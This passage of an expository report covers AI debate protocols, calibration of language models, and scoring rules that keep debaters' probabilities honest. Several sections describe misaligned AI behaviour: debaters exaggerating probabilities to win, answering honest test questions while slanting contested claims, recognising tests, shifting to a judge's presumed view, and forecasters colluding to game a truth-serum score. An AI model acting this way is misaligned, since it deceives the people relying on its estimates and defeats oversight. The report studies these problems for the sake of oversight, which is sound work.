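In Zheng and Zhang's figures for single models on MMLU-Pro, the average gap between confidence and accuracy ranged from 5 points for Qwen 3.5 Plus to 21 points for the smaller Qwen 3.5 35b. The models were also miscalibrated in different directions. GPT-5.4 was more than 70% confident in about 82% of its mistakes, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in about 27%. Claude's average gap was 14 points, but it was right 88% of the time, so overconfidence alone cannot explain the gap, and Claude must often have been underconfident. A rule that narrowed or widened every model's probabilities by the same amount would make some of them worse.

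Forecasts are harder than exam questions. On Douven's 94 later questions, the average of all 15 models' probabilities had a Brier score of 0.313, worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Douven also compared each model with the market price on the date of the model's training cutoff, so that the traders had no later news than the model. The models' Brier scores were still nearly twice the market's on average.

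The World Cup study also found that leading models could not beat the betting market. The models made similar predictions, but their calibration differed sharply. This resembles Cooke's finding that human experts differ more in how well their ranges fit their knowledge than in how good their best guesses are. If the same is true of debaters, seed questions can distinguish between two models that make nearly the same predictions.

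Older results are similar. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* cites a 2025 test on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi, in which leading models were overconfident and mostly did worse than a forecast based on how often such events happen. *Foresight Arena* (2026) lists earlier Brier scores from a forecasting benchmark: 0.136 for the best language model working alone, 0.121 for the general public and 0.096 for expert forecasters. Models have improved quickly since then, so the analyst should test the exact versions that will debate, with the same instructions and tools.

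Debating can make a model's estimate of its own chances of winning less calibrated. In the 2025 experiments by Prasad and Nguyen, models' average confidence of winning rose from 64.1% to 75.2% even when they debated copies of themselves, although two equal opponents should average 50%. When the researchers told the models that their chance was exactly 50%, their confidence still rose from 50.0% to 57.1%. When each side could see the other's stated confidence, the rise was similar, from 63.5% to 74.2%.

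It helped more when Prasad and Nguyen asked the models to consider both why they might win and why their opponent might. Average confidence then rose only from 67.0% to 70.1%. An analyst could include the same instruction when asking for probabilities about shops and air.

Training may help too. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) describes using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the outputs its trainers want, to teach agents to state a confidence from 0 to 10 that matches their accuracy. The agents then learned to use one another's stated confidence when revising their answers. However, they were trying to reach a correct answer and had no side to defend.

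### Two debaters built on the same model

When both debaters run on the same model, the value of their agreement depends on how often they are wrong together. Suppose each is right about 80% of yes-or-no claims. If their errors are independent, their shared answer is right 94% of the time when they agree. If both are wrong on 15% of claims, it is right 83% of the time. If their errors coincide completely, it is right 80% of the time, the same as for one debater alone.

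Pooling has the same problem. Averaging two equally good estimates halves the expected squared error if their errors are uncorrelated, but reduces it by only 5% if the errors have a correlation of 0.9.

Using models from different developers only partly reduces shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. For two closely related Llama models, the rate was 97% on one set of tests. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture agreed more in their errors. More accurate models did too, so models may share more of their errors as they improve.

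*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

Cooke's weights do not account for shared errors, because each debater's weight is its own score divided by the total. Douven tried weights that do, using a statistical model fitted to all 15 models' answers to 160 older questions. The resulting forecasts for 94 later questions had a Brier score of 0.241, compared with 0.313 for the simple average. Models whose errors were more independent tended to get larger weights, whereas accuracy was almost unrelated to the size of the weight. Nine models had negative weights, so a high probability from one of them lowered the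 forecast.

This seems to be only weak evidence against weighting by performance. A score of 0.241 is barely better than the score from always answering 50%, and the learned forecasts beat the simple average on only 46 of the 94 questions. Much of the improvement probably came from replacing confident mistakes with forecasts closer to 50%. A formula that used only two of the models and could only forecast between 27% and 73% scored 0.243. The learned forecasts were somewhat better at separating true statements from false ones, so independence may still have some value.

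With two debaters, the analyst can measure the overlap directly. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) asks each model every question five times, which gives 25 pairs of answers per question for two models. The overlap is the number of pairs in which both give the same wrong answer, divided by the number in which at least one is wrong. Suppose debater A gives the same wrong answer three times and the right one twice, and debater B gives that wrong answer four times and the right one once. Both are right in two of the 25 pairs, so at least one is wrong in 23. They share the wrong answer in 12, so the overlap is 12 out of 23, or 52%.

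For quantities, the analyst can count how often the true answer falls outside both debaters' ranges on the same side. Debate offers the least protection in these cases because neither debater has noticed the mistake, so neither will point it out. If this happens on 15% of the seed questions, the judge should expect a similar rate on the target questions, even when the debaters seem to agree closely.

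## Honest probabilities from a debater that wants to win

In the worked examples so far, debaters are assumed to state the probabilities they believe. That assumption is reasonable for a forecaster who cares only about a proper score, but a debater also wants to win, and exaggerating its probability may help.

### How a reward for winning changes the best answer

Debater B opposes the car ban. Suppose it believes there is a 60% chance that shop vacancy will rise above 12%. The higher the probability it states, the more likely the judge is to take its side.

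As before, *q* is the probability B believes and *p* the one it states. B earns an accuracy score of 1 minus its Brier score, so higher is better here. It also earns λ*p*, where λ is how much a higher stated probability is worth to it. B's expected reward is therefore

1 − *q*(1 − *q*) − (*p* − *q*)² + λ*p*

As *p* rises, this changes at the rate −2(*p* − *q*) + λ. The reward is highest where the rate is zero, which gives

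*p* = *q* + λ/2

If *q* is 0.60 and λ is 0.4, B's best report is 0.80.

| B states | Expected accuracy score | Reward for persuasion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.76 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| 70% | 0.75 | 0.28 | 1.03 |
| 80% | 0.72 | 0.32 | 1.04 |
| 90% | 0.67 | 0.36 | 1.03 |
| 100% | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

Exaggerating by a few points adds almost no penalty, because the penalty grows with the square of the error. The reward for persuasion grows in proportion to the exaggeration, so even a very small λ produces some. A judge who knew λ could recover B's belief by subtracting 20 points from its number, unless B stated 100%, which is its best report for every belief of 80% or more.

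Debater A gains from a low number, so its best report is *q* − λ/2. If A believes 50%, it states 30%. With equal weights, the two debaters' exaggerations cancel, and the pool is 55% whether they exaggerate or not. With the seed-based weights, A has nearly all the influence, so the pool is 30% instead of the 50% it would be if A were honest. A councillor who would drop the ban at a risk of 40% or more would therefore keep it because A exaggerated.

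Performance weights can also change a debater's incentive to exaggerate. If the reward depends on the pooled probability and B's weight is *w*, B's best report is *q* + λ*w*/2. The incentive grows with the debater's weight, so it is almost absent when the weight is near zero and strongest for the debater the judge trusts most.

### Paying back the stake

Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, studied this problem for decisions with a threshold. In his example, a mayor will hold a ceremony in the park unless rain is too likely, in which case she will rent a banquet hall. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner.

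When the decision depends on a threshold, the forecaster gains from exaggerating only if doing so changes the decision. Suppose the council rejects the ban if B states a probability of at least 50%, and rejection is worth 0.04 to B on the scale of the accuracy score. If B believes the probability is 45%, stating 50% lowers its expected accuracy score by only 0.05², or 0.0025, so B will exaggerate. If B believes it is 25%, stating 50% lowers the expected score by 0.0625, which is more than the 0.04 it would gain, so B will state 25%.

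Boutilier proposes paying the expert a proper score minus whatever the decision was worth to her. Her stake then cancels out, so she does best by reporting her true belief. He proves that every payment rule that makes honesty optimal has this form. If the decision maker knows what each outcome is worth to the expert only to within 0.01, a suitable version of the rule limits the expert's gain from lying to 0.01. With the accuracy score used here, she would then misstate her belief by at most ten percentage points. Keeping the threshold secret also weakens the incentive to lie but does not remove it.

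The developer who trains a debater sets its reward, and so knows its stake in winning better than a mayor knows her forecaster's family ties. But subtracting the whole value of winning would leave the debater no reason to argue well. The developer would have to cancel only the part of the reward that comes from the stated probability, for instance by having the judge choose the winner before seeing the probabilities. This would work only if the debaters kept their probabilities out of their speeches and cared only about the verdict, because a debater that also cared about the council's decision would still have a stake in the probabilities it stated.

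### Accurate on seeds, slanted on targets

A good seed score does not show that a debater will be honest about the targets. B has no side to defend when it forecasts takings in a town nobody is arguing about, so λ is zero and B does best by reporting what it believes. B can earn a high weight on such questions and then use it on the contested claim. If nobody will ever score the contested claim, the accuracy term disappears and B does best by reporting 100%.

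A debater can behave this way if it can tell the two kinds of question apart. Some current models can recognise tests, and ordinary seeds are easy to recognise because they are about other places and come without an argument.

The debater may believe the probabilities it reports. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 people at four international debating competitions, which assigned sides at random shortly before each debate. The debaters gave probabilities for factual statements that would help one side if true, and a quadratic scoring rule determined their chance of winning a cash prize. For a motion regretting free movement in the European Union, one statement was that more than 35% of British respondents to a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen area.

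These answers could not help anyone win the debate, so λ in the formula was zero. Debaters still thought a statement more likely to be true if it helped their own side. This shift in factual beliefs persisted after an hour of hearing both sides, and raising the prize from 5 to 50 euros did not detectably reduce it. The shift was smaller among more experienced debaters.

Part of the explanation seems to be that people spend their preparation time on arguments for their own side and fail to allow for this. Arguing a side therefore changed *q* itself, and subtracting the value of winning from the debater's reward would not correct that. The effect was modest, about a fifth of the average in laboratory studies. Language models may not change in the same way, but the experiment would be easy to repeat with them.

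### Arguing against one's own beliefs

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tested whether AI debaters argue better for what they believe. They put 300 questions of opinion, mostly moral dilemmas, to four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. They asked each question several times, then asked it again in different words. At least one model gave inconsistent answers on 155 questions, so the researchers used only the other 145. The formula above assumes that a debater has a stable belief to misreport, and these results suggest that this assumption may not always hold.

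The models then debated each other from both sides, with the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku as judge. All four were more persuasive when they defended the view they had given beforehand. But when GPT-5 compared pairs of arguments by the same model, it rated the one against the model's view as clearer, more relevant and better supported.

The first result is encouraging for debate, since it suggests that debaters are at a disadvantage when they argue for an answer they don't believe. However, the judge chose the same answer in about 85% of the debates on a typical question, regardless of who was arguing for it. The judge may simply have shared the debaters' opinions, which would also make the debaters look more persuasive when sincere. The second result means that a judge cannot infer from a polished argument that the debater believes it, so an honest probability would give the judge information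 that the speeches do not.

When the researchers let a model choose its side and described a judge likely to disagree with it, the model often switched to the judge's presumed view. It rarely switched without such a description. An analyst who wants honest probabilities should therefore collect them before telling the debaters anything about the judge.

The experiment had no correct answers and collected no probabilities, so it cannot show how far a debater would misstate a probability. Prasad and Nguyen's policy debates offer a hint, because the models sometimes gave a confidence number that differed from what their private notes implied.

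### Training models with a proper score

Developers can also build the score into training. Reasoning models are usually given a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess earns as much as a justified answer, so the model learns to guess confidently. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) also had the model state a confidence *c*, and they subtracted a Brier penalty from the reward. The resulting reward is 1 − (*c* − 1)² for a right answer and −*c*² for a wrong one.

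This reward encourages the model to be both right and honest. If an answer has a probability *r* of being right and the model reports that probability, its expected reward is *r* − *r*(1 − *r*), or *r*². An answer with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.64 on average and one with a 40% chance earns 0.16, so the model should choose the answer more likely to be right.

Using the Brier penalty alone would be a mistake, because a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero. The logarithmic score causes a similar problem even with the reward for right answers, because its penalties have no upper limit. A model with a 50% chance of being right would score −0.19 on average for an honest attempt and 0 for a deliberately wrong answer.

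Damani and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so the model would often lack the information to be certain. The table compares results on these questions and six other sets. Calibration error is again the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

| | Accuracy, same kind of question | Calibration error, same kind | Accuracy, other sets | Calibration error, other sets |
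|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The penalty almost eliminated miscalibration on familiar questions and lowered accuracy by about one point. On mathematics problems, it cut the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 and left accuracy almost unchanged at 72.7%. Asking the normally trained model to reason about its uncertainty reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34, so the reward mattered far more than the instructions. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the same combination of rewards and also uses the confidence a model expresses while it reasons.

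The method does not transfer directly to debate, because a debater cannot choose its answer. If a developer replaced "right" with "chosen by the judge" throughout the reward, the debater would learn to state its chance of winning rather than the chance that its claim is true. If the developer rewarded winning but still computed the Brier penalty against the truth, the debater would again exaggerate its probability by λ/2.

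The error of 0.21 on other question sets is much better than 0.46 but still large. A model calibrated on exam-style questions might also lose its calibration when it has a side to defend. Training should therefore include debates on questions with known answers, and score the same number that the judge sees.

### What theory says about choosing a winner

A judge could also try to choose winners by a rule that favors the correct side. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) models a judge who announces a rule in advance and two debaters who care only about winning. In its example, a politician asks two economists whether increases in the minimum wage have coincided with higher or lower productivity. Each economist must provide four historical cases, which the politician checks. One side has 32 cases to choose from and the other has eight.

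Both can easily find four, so the politician learns nothing from the cases alone. But suppose the politician first ranks all possible sets of four cases at random, separately for each economist, and promises to favour whoever submits the higher-ranked set. The economist with 32 cases can form 35,960 sets and the other only 70, so the wrong side wins about 0.2% of the time. The rule works because it rewards having more evidence to choose from. If the economists know each other's cases, other rules can do better.

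The advantage shrinks quickly when the evidence is more even. With 22 cases against 18, the same rule would choose the wrong side about 29% of the time. Heckett and Conitzer also prove that deciding whether an error-free rule exists is NP-complete, so no known method can do it efficiently for every large debate.

The theory depends on arguments that the judge can verify. The economist with eight cases cannot produce a ninth, but any debater can say "80%", so a stated probability cannot count as a case in such a rule. This is a reason to choose the winner on checkable evidence, such as towns where takings fell, and to use the scored probabilities only to inform the decision. But the council cannot learn whether the risk is 30% or 60% from a rule that picks the side with more evidence.

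*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that a debater's probabilities can be slanted even when the verdict is correct. In the paper's protocol, one debater states a series of probabilities and the other can challenge any that look wrong. The judge has to tolerate small errors because honest estimates vary too. A debater with another aim can therefore slant every number slightly within that tolerance and hardly affect its chance of winning. Rewarding accuracy may not stop this if the debater values its other aim more than the reward, which is the same problem as λ in the formula.

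Their partial remedy lets the opponent challenge the average error over a run of reports, which can reveal a consistent slant because honest errors tend to cancel. An analyst could likewise check across many debates whether a debater's probabilities lean towards the side it was arguing. For claims like the one about vacancy, detecting a slant of 20 points would take about 25 answers, while detecting a slant of five points would take nearly 400.

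### Ways to keep debaters honest

Scoring the contested claims once the answers are known is the most direct remedy, but it only limits the exaggeration to λ/2. Multiplying the accuracy score by ten would cut B's exaggeration from 20 points to two. But the vacancy figures will take up to two years to arrive, and by then the developer may have replaced the model. Claims that never resolve need another remedy, such as bets between the debaters.

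Mixing unmarked seeds with the debate's own claims gives a faster check. Suppose the analyst scores only the seeds, only the real claims affect who wins, and B cannot tell the two apart. If a share *s* of the questions are seeds, B's best report is *q* + λ(1 − *s*)/(2*s*). B still exaggerates by 20 points with one seed for every real claim, and by five points with four seeds for every real claim.

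The seeds are hard to disguise. Debaters naturally argue about what happened in other towns, so an analyst with unpublished figures for those towns could ask about them during the debate. But the judge would then hear arguments about the seeds too, which might affect who wins, and a capable model might still work out which questions are tests.

Seed questions can also be relevant to the side the debater is arguing, like the factual statements in Schwardmann and colleagues' surveys. If B overestimates losses in other towns only when it is opposing a ban, the analyst has observed the slant directly. B may still exaggerate less on these questions than on the one that decides the debate.

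With a language model, the analyst can also put the target question to two copies of B's model, one opposing the ban and one supporting it. If they answer 80% and 40%, the 40-point gap measures the effect of having a side, even though nobody knows the true answer. The average, 60%, matches the model's belief if the two sides shift its answer equally in opposite directions. Averaging does not correct any error in that belief.

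Asking for probabilities before assigning sides removes the incentive more simply. If B is equally likely to end up on either side, a higher number is as likely to hurt it as to help it, so its best report is *q*. This also avoids any change in belief from preparing a case. It does not help if B prefers one outcome regardless of its side, or can guess which side it will get. The early number also leaves out anything that emerges during the debate.

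A separate forecaster with no stake in the outcome can read the debate, but the debaters can try to mislead it. *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?* (2026) found that one-sided arguments can change a model's answers, at least on polemical questions. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025), GPT-5 changed its stated belief in up to 72.7% of cases when someone tried to persuade it with relevant facts. This figure does not measure gullibility, because changing one's mind after reading relevant facts is often reasonable. A forecaster that reads both sides may also be harder to mislead. To check, the analyst can score its forecasts on seed questions before and after it reads debates on them.

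For the car-ban debate, it is probably best to collect sealed probabilities from both debaters before assigning sides, then have a separate forecaster revise them after the speeches. The debaters would then have no direct way to gain from giving a false probability, and the judge could see how far the arguments moved the forecast.

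## Scoring claims that cannot be checked

Suppose debater A also says that in twenty years the centre's shops will take more money than they would have without the ban. No analyst can score this claim, because twenty years is too long to wait, and even then nobody could observe what the shops would have taken without the ban. A debater can therefore exaggerate such a claim to help it win, without being penalised.

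The analyst can still rely on the debater's record on other questions, break the claim into parts that the judge can check, test whether the debater's probabilities are consistent with each other, or compare them with other forecasters' probabilities.

### Relying on the seeds

Cooke's model relies only on the debater's record on the seed questions. This works only if the debater's probabilities relate to the truth in the same way on the target questions. For example, if its 90% ranges contain 80% of the seed answers, they should also contain about 80% of the target answers, which nobody will ever see. Studies of human panels support this assumption from one seed question to another, but not from seed questions to target questions.

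Seeds can reveal habits such as overconfidence, but not a slant saved for the contested claim or a mistake that affects only long forecasts.

Better seeds would narrow the gap. For a claim about the next twenty years, the analyst could use towns that closed their streets in the 1990s and have unpublished records of the results. For a claim about the option not taken, the best seeds would come from experiments. If a city had closed 20 of 40 similar streets, chosen at random, the difference in average takings between the two groups would estimate the effect of the closures. The estimate would be too large if shoppers moved from the closed streets to the open ones, but the seed would still be a question about cause. Few cities choose streets at random, so these seeds will be scarce.

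### Obfuscated arguments

Debate was meant to handle claims too big for the judge to check directly. One debater splits a claim into parts, the other picks the part it thinks is wrong, and they repeat this on the chosen part until the judge can check what remains. The method fails if the honest debater cannot find the faulty part. Beth Barnes, who ran debates between people, described this as the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020.

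Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the problem with prime numbers. If someone multiplies two very large primes, a computer can quickly show that the product is not prime, but no known method can find the two factors in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater could say that the product is prime, divide all the possible smaller factors into twenty groups, and claim that no group contains a factor. Its opponent can determine that one of the twenty claims is false but can only guess which, so nineteen times out of twenty it will pick a true claim and the judge will find no error.

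A debater could hide a mistake in the same way in a long traffic model. It need not know where the mistake is either.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate so that the honest side can win without finding the flaw. Debater A is the prover and debater B is the estimator.

1. A says whether the main claim is true, and B gives the probability that it is.
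2. A splits the claim into subclaims, using an agreed rule for how their truth settles the truth of the claim.
3. B gives a probability for each subclaim, which can depend on whether the earlier ones are true.
4. A says whether B's probability for the main claim was too high, too low or about right. A gains if B's new probabilities imply a different figure in the direction A named, and loses if they imply the opposite.
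5. A chooses one subclaim, and the two debaters split and bet again. At the last level, the judge decides whether the chosen subclaim is true.

In the last round, let *p* be B's probability for the subclaim, and let *o* be 1 if the judge finds it true and 0 if not. Let *a* be +1 if A said "too low", −1 if it said "too high" and 0 if it said "about right". A's payoff is *a*(*o* − *p*), and B's is the negative of that.

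Suppose B's estimate is 0.7, A says this is too low, and the judge finds the subclaim true. A gains 0.3 and B loses 0.3. If the judge had found it false, A would have lost 0.7. If the real chance is *c*, a bet on "too low" gains *c* − 0.7 on average, so A comes out ahead on average only if B's estimate is wrong and A picks the right direction.

In the primes example, B can admit that it doesn't know where the flaw is without giving A a bet that is profitable on average. B can say that the main claim is certainly false, that exactly one of the twenty subclaims is false, and that each subclaim has a 95% chance of being true. These estimates are consistent, so A has no inconsistency to exploit. If A bets that one of the 95% estimates is too low, it gains 0.05 nineteen times out of twenty and loses 0.95 the other time, which averages zero. Betting that the estimate is too high also averages zero.

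Payoffs in earlier rounds are smaller by a factor the designer chooses. A also gets a small starting reward if its answer matches one drawn at random using B's first probability. This reward makes honesty worthwhile for A, because an honest B will agree with a true answer and reject a false one.

### What the proofs guarantee

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results, completeness and soundness. Let *V* be A's total payoff, *d* the number of times the debaters split a claim, and ρ a measure of how delicate A's argument is (explained below).

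Completeness means that an honest prover can earn a reward whatever the estimator does. If A can answer every subclaim correctly and its argument is no more delicate than ρ allows, its expected payoff is

E[*V*] ≥ 1/ρ^(*d*+1)

Soundness means that a dishonest prover earns less. For any strategy A might use, some estimator can hold its average payoff over many questions to

E[*V*] ≤ P(A is correct)/ρ^(*d*+1) + η

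where η is a small allowance that B can shrink by doing more work. A prover that is right on 80% of questions can therefore earn little more than 80% of what an honest one earns. If the conditions for completeness each fail on at most 1% of questions, and training comes close enough to the best strategies, the prover will be wrong on fewer than 5% of them.

These guarantees hold only on average, so a false claim can still win a particular debate. The estimator also has to adapt to the prover it faces, which is why Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating B several times for each update to A.

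The proof builds B's probabilities by starting with equal ones and correcting them whenever A could tell them from the truth. Nobody can run this procedure, because each correction requires knowing the truth. The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists and doesn't need much more computing power than A, but not how to train one. The bound on that computing power grows by a factor of eight for every extra subclaim at each step, so the theory suits arguments that split into a few parts at a time.

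### Stable arguments

An argument is ρ-stable if small errors in the probabilities of its subclaims cannot add up to a large error in the main claim. More exactly, if every subclaim's probability is wrong by at most ε, the main claim's probability is wrong by at most ρε.

Suppose a drug counts as effective if more than half of twelve trials support it, and eight do. At least two of the eight would have to be wrong to overturn the conclusion. If B gives each of the eight a 5% chance of being wrong, the expected number of mistakes is 0.4. Since a reversal takes at least two mistakes, its probability is at most half that, or 20%. This is four times 5%, so the argument has ρ = 4. An argument with twenty steps that must all be right has ρ = 20, because a 5% chance of error in each step can be enough to make the argument certainly false.

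This difference matters to an honest prover. Suppose the debaters split the claim once and the designer sets ρ at 4. If B accepts that the drug works, A earns 1/4², or about 0.06. B can avoid this loss by denying that the drug works, but to keep its numbers consistent it must give each supporting trial only a 75% chance of being sound. A then picks one trial, says its probability is too low and gains 0.25, so B loses more by lying than by accepting the claim.

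With the twenty-step argument, B can deny a true conclusion by giving each step a 95% probability. A gains only 0.05, so B does better by lying. The same reply rightly defeated the false claim about the prime, and the protocol rejects both claims because it cannot distinguish the two cases. Setting ρ at 20 would protect the honest prover but cut its reward to 1/400, and training would need far more debates to learn from such a weak signal.

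The main theorem in the first version of the paper (2025) was wrong because its definition of stability overlooked the possibility that subclaims fail together. The definition limited the error in each subclaim's probability given the results of the others. If each of the eight trials has at most a 5% chance of being wrong whatever happens to the rest, two or more are wrong less than 6% of the time. But B could say that the trials fail in pairs. Each trial would still have a 5% chance of being wrong, yet the conclusion would fail 20% of the time. The July 2026 version counts such cases. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and are now among the authors.

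It is an open question how many true claims have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) say in *Prover-Estimator Debate* that such arguments exist whenever enough independent evidence supports the truth, but that a judge may be unable to tell whether the evidence is independent. In a comment on their post, Barnes praised the mathematics but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscation is a problem. She pointed out that a model may know something without having a compact and stable argument for it.

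### A simpler protocol with the same limit

A later design, from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), drops the probabilities. The prover says which subclaims are true. Its opponent can win at once by showing that the argument is more delicate than the agreed ρ. Otherwise the opponent picks a subclaim at random, with odds calculated from the argument's structure, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

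In the drug example, a prover that lies about the conclusion must also lie about at least two of the eight trials it counts as support. An opponent that picks one of the eight at random has at least a one in four chance of picking one the prover lied about. In general, the opponent catches a false answer with probability at least ρ^(−*d*). With ρ = 4 and two levels of splitting (*d* = 2), this bound is 1 in 16, so 47 debates would catch a lie at least 95% of the time. With ρ = 20, the bound is 1 in 400, and reaching 95% would take about 1,200 debates.

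This protocol works for each question, not just on average, and the opponent does not have to adapt to the prover. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it can learn about the judge only by asking it questions, so the problem with delicate arguments is hard to avoid. A council could use this design to check A's evidence, but it would have no probabilities to score.

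The judge's time is less of an obstacle. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that a judge can settle a debate about a million-step calculation by reading about 23 bits of the transcript. However, the result assumes debaters powerful enough to find any flaw, which rules out obfuscation.

### Tests and limits

Guan and Hou (2026) describe their study, *When Debate Fails*, as the first full test of prover-estimator debate with trained language models. They used reading comprehension questions about long passages and small Llama models with one to eight billion parameters. Stronger models stood in for the judge. They trained the estimator to minimise its Brier score and rewarded the prover for exposing bad estimates and reaching correct answers.

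Neither the prover nor the estimator learned much. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimates stayed close to 50%.

Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and the way models learn, and say that scale was not the only cause. Their evidence doesn't establish that, because the incentives cannot matter until a model can split a claim sensibly. They also kept the debates shallow and included no arguments with hidden flaws, so whether the protocol defeats obfuscation in practice remains untested.

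Even a perfect version of the protocol could test only whether debater A had described the evidence for its twenty-year claim correctly, not whether the forecast was right. A could propose the rule that the ban will help the shops if most of twelve similar towns with bans did better than towns without one. The judge could then check one town's records, and A would risk losing if it had misreported them. But the judge must accept the rule before the debate starts, and no record from another town can show that this city will follow the pattern.

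The method also depends on the judge's answers at the bottom level. In the discussion under the 2025 post, Irving agreed that systematic human bias could undermine it. He also said that B must know roughly what A knows, which is a reasonable assumption for two copies of one model but not for a weak estimator facing a strong prover.

### Checking that the probabilities fit together

Prover-estimator debate already pays A for finding inconsistencies in B's estimates. An analyst can look for them directly, without a judge or a known answer. Probabilities are coherent if they obey the rules of probability:

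- The probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to 100%.
- The probability that two things both happen is no higher than the probability of either.
- The probability of both equals the probability of one times the probability of the other given the first.

Suppose debater B gives a 50% chance that the department store will leave, an 80% chance of high vacancy if it does, and a 30% chance that both will happen. Multiplying the first two estimates gives a 40% chance that both will happen, so the three estimates are incoherent.

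If B treated these numbers as fair prices, someone who knew nothing about shops could take its money. B should be willing to pay €80 for a ticket that pays €100 if vacancy is high, with a refund if the store stays. It should also be willing to pay €40 for a ticket that pays €80 if the store leaves, and to sell for €30 a ticket that pays the buyer €100 if the store leaves and vacancy is high. The table shows B's gain or loss in euros.

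| Outcome | Ticket on high vacancy if the store leaves | Ticket on the store leaving | Ticket sold on both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store leaves, vacancy is high | +20 | +40 | −70 | −10 |
| Store leaves, vacancy is not high | −80 | +40 | +30 | −10 |
| Store stays | 0 | −40 | +30 | −10 |

B loses €10 whatever happens. The analyst knows this before the bets are settled, so the check works just as well on claims that will never be settled.

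Checking whether a debater's probabilities are consistent also works for the option not taken. If a debater gives a 30% chance of high vacancy with the ban and 20% without it, its overall probability of high vacancy must lie between the two, depending on the probability it assigns to the council adopting the ban. An overall figure of 35% would be a mistake, even though only one of the two outcomes can ever be observed.

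Incoherent probabilities can also be improved without further evidence. If B gives 30% to a claim and 60% to its negation, changing these to 35% and 65% lowers the sum of the two Brier scores by 0.005 whether the claim is true or false. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) cites a general proof that for any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set is closer to the truth whichever claims are true.

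They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of LLaMA-2 on 24 pairs of events, such as rainy and cold weather on a random day in England. They asked for each probability separately, then checked combinations of the probabilities that should cancel out. All four models gave incoherent probabilities, in much the same way as people do, though the larger models were less incoherent. These models date from 2023, so the size of their errors is weak evidence about current debaters. The more recent models that Prasad and Nguyen tested failed a similar test when both sides of a debate predicted that they would win.

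An analyst who checks only whether a debater's probabilities for a claim and its negation add up to 100% can miss a fault. One explanation that Zhu and Griffiths discuss for incoherent probabilities is that models pull every probability towards the middle. Suppose a debater believes a claim is 30% likely but says 34%, and believes its negation is 70% likely but says 66%. The stated probabilities still add up to 100%. But suppose it believes there is a 30% chance that the store leaves and a 20% chance that vacancy is high although the store stays. It will say 34% and 26%, which add up to 60%, but it will say 50% for the chance that at least one of the two happens.

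The analyst should ask the questions in separate sessions, since a debater that sees them together can calculate answers that are consistent. Coherence checks can show that some of a debater's numbers must be wrong, but they can't show that the numbers are right, because a debater can lie coherently. If A gives its twenty-year claim a 99% chance and the negation 1%, it passes the check, but so would a debater that gave the claim 1% and the negation 99%.

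### Scoring forecasters against each other

When there is no known answer to score forecasts against, the analyst can compare them with one another. In Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, each forecaster gives an answer and predicts how many others will give each answer. Answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted earn higher scores.

Suppose ten forecasters say whether the ban will leave the shops better off in twenty years. Four say yes and six say no, but all ten had predicted that only 25% would say yes. The first part of each forecaster's score is the natural logarithm of their answer's actual share divided by its predicted share. This is ln(0.40/0.25), or 0.47, for "yes" and ln(0.60/0.75), or −0.22, for "no". The second part penalises bad predictions of the shares, and here it lowers everyone's score by 0.05.

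The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Someone who has seen good evidence for "yes" will expect more people to say "yes" than someone without that evidence would, and so will expect "yes" to be more common than the group predicts. Each member then does best by answering honestly if the others do, provided that the group is large (two debaters are far too few) and its members start from the same background beliefs and have separate evidence.

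The score cannot detect an error that all the forecasters share. If all ten are copies of one model and all answer no, the two parts of the score cancel and each forecaster gets zero, whether or not "no" is right.

Collusion can produce worse results. Suppose all ten forecasters believe the answer is no, but six agree to say yes and to predict that 60% will say yes. The four honest forecasters say no and predict that 10% will say yes. When predictions differ, the method uses their geometric average, which is 29% for yes and 55% for no. Each colluder scores 0.72 and each honest forecaster scores −1.08.

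A related rule picks the answer that is more common than predicted. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026) studied this rule for language models in *Beyond Majority Voting*. They inferred the predictions from how often the models' answers agreed. They proved that, in their setting, the right answer's expected lead is no larger under this rule than under a majority vote. They suggest that the rule helps human crowds by correcting systematic biases, and that these biases are weaker in language models.

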